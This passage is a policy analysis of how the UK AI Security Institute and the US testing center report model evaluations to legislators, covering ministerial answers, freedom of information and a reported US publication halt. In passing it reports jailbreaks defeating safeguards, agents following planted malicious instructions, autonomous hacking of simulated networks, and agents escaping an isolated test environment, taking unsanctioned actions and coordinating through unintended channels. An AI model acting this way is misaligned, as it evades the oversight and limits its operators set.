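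| Which model | Withheld | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Method | Outlined; details of high-risk tasks withheld | A hardened simulated network, with safeguards off and no active defenders |
| Result | From under 9% to 50% | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run; median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Threshold for concern | None | OpenAI's own "Critical" level for hacking |
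| Developer's response | None | Tighter safeguards at launch, according to OpenAI |
| Date | Late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 | November 10 to 13 for GPT-6.2 Astra |

The legislator can conclude from the apprentice-level figure that the best models went from nearly always failing at beginners' hacking tasks to succeeding about half the time, in roughly two years. That is good reason to expect further improvement and to put money into cyber defense. The figure doesn't show whether any particular model could break into a company, or whom to call as a witness.

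The December report supports much more specific conclusions. Two OpenAI models reliably broke into a hardened simulated network without human help. The median cost was $168, which would deter hardly any criminals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, so the ability seems to have arrived within months. However, the institute noted that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

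The legislator also learns that the result supports OpenAI's decision to place the models at "Critical", the top level of its risk framework. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. A committee could ask the company how it vets those users and who checks the vetting, which it could not do if it had only a percentage for the whole industry.

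Several important facts are missing from both:

- how hard it would be to make the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra do the same thing with its safeguards on
- whether the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or other companies would do as well on Zero Energy, which the institute plans to test later
- whether an alert security team would have caught the attack
- what level of capability would lead the British government to act, since "Critical" is OpenAI's threshold and not the government's
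- which other models the institute has tested without publishing anything, because ministers refuse to say which ones it tests

The government threshold is missing partly because of what the institute chooses to report. In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute said it assesses some systems against the companies' own risk thresholds, but it did not say which systems had crossed one. Even without names, a legislator would learn more from being told that several systems had crossed a threshold than from being told only that scores were rising.

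### The argument over aggregation

Trends are more useful than single results for some decisions, because a law usually covers every developer and lasts for years, while a named model can be out of date within months. A single score depends heavily on how the testers set up the test. The institute raised one leading model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the software around it. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing effort. Pooling many tests doesn't remove these effects, but it makes a legislator less likely to overreact to one lucky run or setup error.

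Naming can also be unfair to the developers that cooperate. The December report covers only OpenAI's models, so a careless reader could conclude that they are uniquely dangerous, when a competitor's model might do just as well on the same tests. If most of the bad press goes to companies that hand over their models early, they will have a reason to stop.

Trends also go out of date. In December 2025 the institute wrote that frontier models still struggled with realistic, multi-stage hacking challenges. About four months later, Mythos Preview completed one such challenge, The Last Ones. A committee that relied on the Trends Report through the summer of 2026 would have had a badly outdated picture, which the named reports would have corrected.

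A more serious objection is that aggregation hides which developer has the problem. How much this matters depends on what the institute measured. The danger from hacking ability depends mostly on the most capable model available, so a line showing the best score so far gives a legislator most of what they need. For safeguards, the least protected of the capable models matters most, because a criminal can choose which product to use.

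Suppose testers try to break the safeguards on four equally capable models. The model from Fennel, an invented company, takes them 30 hours, and its three rivals' models take 12 hours, 9 hours and 10 minutes. The longest time is 30 hours and the average is nearly 13. Both numbers look fairly reassuring, even though anyone who tries the weakest model will quickly get what they want. A legislator also can't tell from either number whether to write a law for the whole industry or call in one chief executive.

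The institute did report that safeguards varied a lot between systems, which is more honest than publishing only an average. It said the differences usually came from how much effort a company put into its defenses and which systems it chose to protect. Legislation could change those business decisions. That makes the missing names a bigger problem, because legislators can't compare the companies that made good decisions with the ones that didn't.

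So the case for naming is stronger for safeguards than for capabilities, yet the institute's main named reports of 2026 have been about capabilities. It did name Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed to stop attempted cyber operations, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a capability report is easier for a company to accept, particularly when it has already given the model the highest risk rating.

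Security partly explains the difference, since a developer may need time to fix a weakness before attackers learn which model has it. That reason gets weaker with time. In Model A's case, the attack was already public, and the model was at least six months old by December 2025. Naming it would have posed little security risk if its developer had already fixed the weakness. Otherwise, attackers would have learned where a known method worked, but legislators could also have asked the company why it had left a 10-minute attack unfixed for so long.

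## What British ministers tell Parliament about the testing

A British legislator who wants to know about a test that the institute hasn't published usually has to ask a minister. Since 2024, members of both Houses have mostly asked which developers let the institute test their models before release. A full answer would reveal that a test took place and which model was tested, but not the method or the score. The AI minister declined to give that information in January 2026, but by July he had volunteered most of it.

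### The request for names

The institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the problem on May 28, 2024, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. It wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report the developer's justification. The Bletchley agreement had no legal force, so publicity was about the only penalty available.

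The select committee can call ministers as witnesses, but it had little information of its own about whether a public body could do its job, so it relied on news reports. Computer Weekly noted that the committee cited Politico.

The government's reply came out on January 10, 2025, more than seven months later and after a general election, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI* that ministers said the institute was working with multiple developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Ministers also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, and Clark (2025) repeated a more general promise of AI legislation in *Artificial Intelligence* that July.

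Officials gave totals more readily. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In October 2025 a member asked for an assessment of how mandatory testing would affect risks to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute had tested over 30 models and that their capabilities were clearly rising, but he named no developer and did not give the assessment (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Six months later he was still using the figure of "over 30", so members could no longer learn much from it about how fast the work was going.

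### "Running commentary"

On January 2, 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered twelve days later that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it could access, "due to commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

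The member had asked about one past event at each of four companies, and only about models that were already public, not for a running commentary. Revealing a launch date might cause commercial harm before the launch, but it can't afterward. Narayan also cited both grounds together without saying which applied to which company, so nobody could challenge either.

Part of what Narayan declined to confirm about Anthropic was already public. Two months earlier, his department's testers at the institute had published findings about a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model when the member asked.

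He gave similar replies about xAI's chatbot Grok. On February 10, in *Grok*, Narayan (2026) declined to say whether the institute had assessed the chatbot for harms before launch. On March 5 a member asked what information the department held on the institute's assessment of Grok, and Narayan (2026) declined again.

These refusals probably did Parliament more harm than the one in January, because Grok had already done damage. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan replied that some of the images were illegal, but did not say whether the institute had analyzed Grok at all. xAI may have refused access, in which case a legislator would want a law on access. If the testers examined Grok and missed the problem, the legislator would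 want to ask the institute hard questions. If they only tested it for something else, such as hacking, the legislator would want to widen the institute's remit.

### The names come out

Narayan started naming developers three weeks after the second Grok answer. The table compares his answers with one a minister gave in the Lords.

| Date in 2026 | What the member asked about | What the minister disclosed |
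|---|---|---|
| January 14 | Early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta | Nothing |
| February 10 and March 5 | Assessment of Grok | Nothing about Grok |
| March 27 | AI and national security | OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed flaws the institute found before release |
| April 28 | AI safety | The models tested included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| May 20 | Contact with developers, particularly Anthropic | The institute had worked on Mythos before its release |
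| June 16 (Lords) | AI and national security | The institute had both Mythos and Fable before release |
| July 8 | Whether the institute tests all models or some | It had evaluated all recent "core" models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI |

The March disclosure, by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the April one, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, were both in written answers. Ministers being more cautious in writing than when talking freely therefore does not seem to explain this.

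The May exchange is also odd because Narayan brought up the testing of Mythos before its release without being asked. Sir Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, had asked about engagement with the companies and about a cybersecurity bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Narayan said that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models". If he counts xAI and Meta as frontier companies, his statement partly answers the January question. In June the Lords heard that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

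The July evidence is the most detailed. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard argued that the institute couldn't compel companies to hand over their models and was therefore not testing any of them. Narayan corrected him, saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to the proprietary models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Maynard asked whether that meant all of the models or some, Narayan said he didn't know about the first generation, but that "for the recent models we have evaluated all the core frontier models".

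Maynard then asked how thorough the tests had been. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models. He said the evaluations were in the "safety cards", the documents that developers publish about their models, and offered the committee further detail.

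Both men could be right, because testers can evaluate a model and still run out of time or not get to check the version the company releases. So a member who learned only that the institute had evaluated every recent core model would have been more reassured than the details justified. Narayan's remark about safety cards also suggests that members get some of those details from documents the developers write.

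The assurance was soon out of date. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had released a model without UK testing.

### Whether the fact of a test is sensitive

If the government could name three developers in July, it could probably have named at least some of them in January. Most of the disclosures reflected well on ministers, since they showed that companies had fixed flaws and that Britain had access other countries lacked. Ministers refused to say more when a full answer might have exposed a gap, so convenience probably played some part in what they disclosed.

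The developers' wishes may also explain some of this. Ministers had less reason to be discreet once a company had described the institute's tests in its own documents. That would explain why they later spoke openly about Mythos, but not why they were discreet in January, when the institute's work on Claude Opus 4.5 was already public.

A better argument for refusing is that officials have to decline even the easy questions, so that a refusal doesn't give away the answer to a hard one. If ministers confirmed every test that took place, a "no comment" about Meta would reveal that Meta had said no. Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny for the same reason. But this only works if ministers do it every time. After July, anyone could compare the lists of names and notice that xAI and Meta were missing, so the government had lost most of the protection and still hadn't given Parliament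 a direct answer.

Naming a gap in testing before a model's launch could reveal the developer's release plans, but that reason for confidentiality no longer applies once the model is out. The security argument looks weak at any time, because an attacker learns very little from knowing only that a test took place.

The risk to cooperation is more serious. Companies can stop cooperating without penalty, and Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". He was arguing that a law could upset a working arrangement, but public shaming could upset it too. A company that declined once may agree next time if nobody has embarrassed it. The science committee took the opposite view in 2024, expecting the prospect of being named to push developers to take part.

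A little evidence supports the committee. The press reported Anthropic's gap in September, and in December the company still told Parliament that it valued its work with the institute. This is only one company, and journalists named it, not a minister. Even so, I would be surprised if a minister did much damage by confirming, after a launch, whether the institute had early access.

### What reaches ministers

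Ministers almost certainly have access to more than they tell Parliament. Narayan told the July hearing that the institute shares its understanding of the models with national security agencies and the NCSC to help protect critical infrastructure. He also said the institute talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute's findings would inform existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief.

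None of this establishes what a minister receives after a test, which could be the full report or a one-page summary with no threshold for concern. Narayan's offer of further detail implies that he could get named results if he asked. His uncertainty about the first generation of models suggests that he relied on recent briefings and hadn't seen the whole record. The institute's November letter to the prime minister ran to four pages, so the evidence that reaches the prime minister may be quite condensed.

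The information ministers volunteer is more general. On September 7, after a summer in which AI agents had taken unintended harmful actions, Narayan (2026) made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*. He attributed the incidents to OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute, and described some of them. One agent had used an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, and in another case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through unintended channels. But he didn't say which of these happened at which organization, and he named no models. To show the pace of progress, he cited a result the institute had published in May, that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

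Three days earlier Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked Narayan sharper questions in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and how confident the government was in the developers' own pre-release tests. The statement answered neither question, though she had given him until September 18 to reply.

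### Which committee does the asking

Commons committees mostly shadow government departments, so moving the institute also made it less clear which committee should scrutinize it. The Cabinet Office announced the move on July 22, 2026. The prime minister wanted a taskforce at the center of government to run AI strategy and the Cabinet Office to lead on the civil service's use of AI. Responsibility for the institute moved along with those jobs. The government cited strategy and adoption, and gave no reason specific to testing.

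The science committee had scrutinised the department that Burnham abolished. In August Onwurah complained that ministers still hadn't confirmed where the department's teams were going (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally examines the Cabinet Office, but in practice Liam Byrne's business committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has done much of the work since then. Its formal remit covers the business department and its public bodies, which don't include the institute. It still has some basis for scrutinising the institute, because Narayan is a minister in both departments.

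Byrne's committee eventually got a public hearing with the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne had told him that a meeting was "central to us gathering the evidence we need", and Narayan (2026) wrote on September 23 that he looked forward to meeting Byrne in October. De Zoete appeared on the afternoon of October 13 with the Cabinet Office's most senior official, after a panel from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

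The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had heard Narayan's assurance in July but evidently did not think it was enough. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, warned that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". The report also warned that cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

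It is unclear whether any committee has had a private or classified briefing on test results. The October meeting began with 45 minutes in private, but committees routinely meet that way to plan their questions. Narayan's July offer of further detail could have led to a confidential briefing, although Byrne was still asking for a meeting with the institute two months later. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, can read classified material. The NCSC is part of one of those agencies, so the committee could in principle ask about findings the institute had passed to the NCSC.

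Byrne has since tried to get confidential access directly from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had published a redacted report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On December 4, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused to give the committee the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

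Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but argued that it didn't rule out showing the report to a committee in confidence, and he asked for the report by December 11. I think he has the better argument here. Anthropic says it is worried about competitors, and a committee that kept the material secret would not help them. The company would still have to trust every member and official who read it.

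### Asking under freedom of information law

A minister can turn down an MP's written question in one sentence, and the MP cannot appeal to an outside body. An MP may therefore do better by filing a freedom of information request, as anyone can. To refuse the request, officials have to cite a specific exemption and may have to defend it to the Information Commissioner, so "commercial and security sensitivities" would not be enough.

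The nearest comparison for a request about test results is a ruling on the Home Office from June 8, 2026. Someone had asked for information about the evaluation of pilots of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office decided that the department could withhold it under two exemptions, one for information that somebody else provided in confidence and one for the formulation of government policy.

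The confidence exemption is a poor fit for scores that the institute's own staff produced. The policy exemption could cover them, since it applies to information from any source that relates to policy the government is still making. The institute exists partly to inform policy, and ministers haven't settled how to regulate frontier models, so officials can plausibly rely on this exemption until they do.

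Officials must weigh the public interest before using the exemption, though, and once the government has made its decision, the exemption no longer covers statistics that informed the decision, which test scores seem to be. The Home Office was also evaluating tools for its own casework, which is closer to policymaking than testing a chatbot that a company already sells. For results it plans to publish, the institute might instead use a separate exemption for ongoing research, if early release would harm the work.

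Narayan told a committee in public in July that the institute had evaluated recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so officials would find it difficult to justify refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists for those models. They could still try to refuse for Grok.

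## What the US center published, and the June 2026 order to stop

In late 2024, the US center and the UK institute jointly published detailed reports on two new American models that they had tested before release. The reports named the models, and members of Congress could read them within weeks of the models' release. The center has not published a report on pre-release testing of an American model since. Its later evaluations covered Chinese models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing those too.

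### Two reports on American models

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the joint report followed four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the report on that model followed 13 days later. The results below come from the public summaries: US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024). US AISI was the center's name at the time. All figures are percentages, and a higher score means a more capable model.

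| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model in that report | o1 | Best comparison model in that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK institute: apprentice-level hacking | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| US center: improving other AI models | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| UK institute: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK institute: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

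The US and UK hacking results conflicted for both models. The US center found Sonnet slightly worse than the best comparison model and o1 better, while the UK institute found the reverse. Some of these gaps were tiny. Sonnet fell short by one challenge out of 40 on the US test, and the testers warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The o1 version they received also had trouble using software tools, so they adapted their setup to get useful results. Having both governments' results was useful because a legislator who saw only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

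Scores also shifted between the reports. In November, Sonnet scored 57% on the US center's test of how well a model can improve other AI models. In December, none of the comparison models, which included Sonnet, scored above 49%. Either the center changed the test or the scores vary a lot from run to run.

The Sonnet report also covered safeguards. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards on the version the US center tested, and the UK institute had similar success. The o1 report had no results on safeguards.

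The governments disagreed about what was safe to publish on biology. The US center reported that Sonnet did about as well as other models on multiple-choice research questions and in most cases much worse than human experts. With access to specialized biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both reports "at this time" and gave no reason. Its tests may have been more sensitive, or its officials more cautious.

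Each report identified the model the institutes had tested, described the tests, and gave the results. The full technical report on Sonnet, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages. However, the summaries set no threshold for concern. The testers gave each company their findings before release, but the public did not learn what the company changed in response.

Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, helped with the hacking tests of o1. The intelligence agency's involvement did not prevent the center from publishing the results less than two weeks after the model's launch.

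### Reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The center, by then called CAISI, released the first evaluation on September 30, 2025. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

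In the evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates".

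In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, which also made Kimi K3. The center considered it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It also measured censorship by language, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

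CAISI (2026) published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1 that was mostly about how far behind China was. DeepSeek's own results showed that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but the center's tests showed that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The center combined many benchmarks into one score by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center estimated these values from the test results and put abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5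 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 solves half the time.

In 2025 the center had found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in this report it said that V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. Publishing a result unfavorable to American industry is some evidence that the center's staff were still reporting what they found, even though the administration had wanted these reports partly to show American superiority.

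However, the V4 report had no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. So the center had already started publishing less about Chinese models before anyone reported an order to stop.

### More than 40 evaluations, six public reports

Four days after the V4 report, NIST announced that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. The table lists those the center is known to have published as reports by then.

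| Published | Models tested | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, US) | No |
| November 19, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, US) | Yes |
| December 18, 2024 | o1 (OpenAI, US) | Yes |
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (China) | No |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, China) | No |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | No |

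The Llama report is a marginal case because US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore AISI mainly wanted to learn how to run tests together, and they used old benchmarks that they expected to reveal little about the model.

That makes six reports on eight models. NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. If it counts models, the center had published at most 20% of its evaluations, and if it counts reports, at most 15%. These figures could be slightly low, because NIST's June 2026 list of the center's updates left out the Kimi K2 Thinking report and may have missed others. The list also includes technical guidance, such as papers on the statistics of AI testing, which is useful to specialists but doesn't show legislators what any particular model can do.

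Only two of the six reports concerned unreleased American models, and both appeared under President Biden. NIST did not disclose how many of the more than 40 evaluations involved unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The unpublished results therefore probably include some of the best evidence about what American models can do if someone gets past their safeguards.

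The companies disclosed some of the center's other work and chose what to include. OpenAI disclosed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* revealed that the US and UK governments had tested the jailbreak defenses on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

### Why the center could report on Chinese models

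DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so the center needed neither their permission nor a confidentiality agreement to test them. It ran DeepSeek's V4 on cloud-based chips with settings DeepSeek recommended. DeepSeek couldn't retaliate by refusing access to its next model unless it stopped publishing weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. After a release, the center can still use the public version and report on it. The V4 report did this indirectly by giving named scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 as comparisons. But only the developer can provide early access or a version with the safeguards off. The center might lose that access if it published a critical report, even where no contract forbids publication.

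As a result, Congress got better public evidence from the US government about Chinese models than about American ones, which it can regulate more easily. The comparison scores partly made up for this, but they would also have stopped if the center had stopped reporting on China.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of measuring AI models' most dangerous hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gave NIST, the center's parent, only a consulting role and did not name the center.

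The director of the NSA determines the threshold after consulting other officials. The order classifies the measurement process but does not say whether the threshold itself must be secret. It probably will be, since a precise threshold would have to refer to the classified tests. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order did not define a covered frontier model. Members therefore could not tell from the order which products the government considered dangerous enough to review.

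The agencies may share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took this to mean that the NSA director decides when to share, but that reading is doubtful. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director just after telling the agencies to "determine the threshold", so the phrase more naturally refers to the threshold. If so, the agencies running the process decide together what to share, and nobody in particular is accountable for a refusal.

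The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

If Fennel, the invented company, submits Fennel 3 and the model crosses the threshold, officials may tell Fennel and outside researchers. The order doesn't require them to tell Congress that the model crossed the threshold, or even that they tested it, but it doesn't forbid them from doing so. By contrast, the center published two reports under its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

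### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9 that administration officials had directed the center to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the sources' account.

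The reason given for the order was officials' growing worry that someone could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, and said many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

The struggle over who controlled testing may also have mattered. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross and Bessent were at odds by the middle of the month, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The security reason may still be true, but an official who wanted the new process to be the government's main source of judgments about AI would also have had a motive to keep the center quiet.

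The order's measurement process covers only cyber capabilities, while the reported pause covered the center's public reports on models in general. Concern about biological weapons could justify a wider pause. It is harder to see how concern about cyber capabilities or biological weapons would justify withholding results on software engineering, cost or Chinese censorship.

### Does publishing results help attackers?

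A criminal can learn from a published score which model is worth using. A detailed report can also show which parts of an attack the model handles well and which it still needs help with. If the testers switched off the model's safeguards, the results show how much an attacker would gain by breaking those safeguards. If the model has open weights, its developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

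For hacking, this argument is weaker than it first appears, because someone with a list of targets can try several models and find out fairly quickly which one works. The American halt could also keep secret only what nobody else published. Developers publish their own test results at launch, and the UK institute has kept reporting on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by name. In December 2026, for example, an attacker could check a British government website to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network.

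The argument is stronger for biology. Testing whether a model's laboratory instructions work takes equipment, materials and skill, and it may attract attention. A government result could save a would-be attacker that effort. The UK institute also seems to have been more cautious about biology, since it published its hacking scores for Sonnet and o1 but not its biology findings.

Another argument for secrecy is that developers can train their models on published tests, which makes the scores useless. The V4 report seems to offer an example. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on a public software benchmark, but by 34 points on PortBench, a private test the center built.

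But that gap is not good evidence that DeepSeek trained on the public test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, trailing GPT-5.5 by 8 points on the public benchmark and 37 on PortBench. The simplest explanation is that the public test had become too easy to separate the models. In any case, the argument supports keeping the questions secret, which the center can do while publishing the scores, as it did with PortBench.

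If the NSA builds a classified test from its own knowledge of how attacks work, even a description of what a model passed could reveal which attacks the agency considers important. That is a good reason to keep some results classified, but it doesn't apply to tests the center built from public material. For example, the center's main hacking benchmark in the V4 report used challenges from a platform at Arizona State University.

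A short pause would also have been reasonable while officials worked out which results were sensitive. But the order set an August 1 deadline for the classified process and the voluntary framework, and the center still wasn't publishing in November. Although officials may need longer than 60 days to do this properly, the reason for a temporary pause becomes less convincing the longer the pause lasts.

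### Two letters from Congress

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he cited the Journal's article as his source for news of the halt. He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but he objected to the halt, arguing that open findings help other researchers and give American companies a trusted source of information. He also said the center's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

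Budd asked officials to let the center keep working alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". The request was modest, since he did not set a deadline, ask for the legal basis of the instruction, or ask to see the withheld reports himself. But his letter is evidence that the president's opponents were not the only people who objected to the halt.

In a sharper letter on August 13, Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports. He also complained that the center had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had told it to study them in its own Action Plan, and asked whether it would test future Chinese models for either (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If the center was no longer running these tests, lifting the halt would not bring the results back.

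He also cited experts who believed that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones. The center's latest overall estimate, from May, was about eight months. A shorter lead gives Congress less time to legislate before dangerous capabilities become available in models that anyone can download. The experts might have been wrong, or China might have narrowed the gap since May. An updated estimate from the center would have helped Congress decide which explanation was right, but the center has not published one.

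Both men relied on press reports for the instruction itself. Neither could compel an answer alone, and Khanna's party did not control the House.

### What appeared after June

Khanna's letter quoted the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which was released on July 23 and updated on August 12. Its release seems to contradict the report that the center had stopped publishing. It is the only model evaluation from the center known to have appeared after the halt.

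Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier, so the testers could evaluate it before Moonshot published the weights, which it planned to do by July 27. The testers ran only a limited set of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. A second test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used a flaw to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so with an average of 20. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June.

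The July assessment differs from the May V4 report in two ways that matter to Congress. First, it described only what "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" could do, without naming them, while the V4 report gave scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Second, it covered only hacking, so it had no results on censorship and no overall estimate of China's lag in months.

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research. This fairly described the previous three months, but the halt had not been complete before that. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models because of the Action Plan, or because the UK institute could have published the assessment on its own. The instruction may also never have covered joint work.

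The exception makes it harder to defend the halt by arguing that published results help attackers. Days before anyone could download Kimi K3, the assessment publicly reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. That probably helped attackers somewhat, but it also warned companies and governments about a model they were about to face. Officials accepted this trade-off for a Chinese model and have not publicly explained why they would not accept it for an American one.

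### Who runs the center

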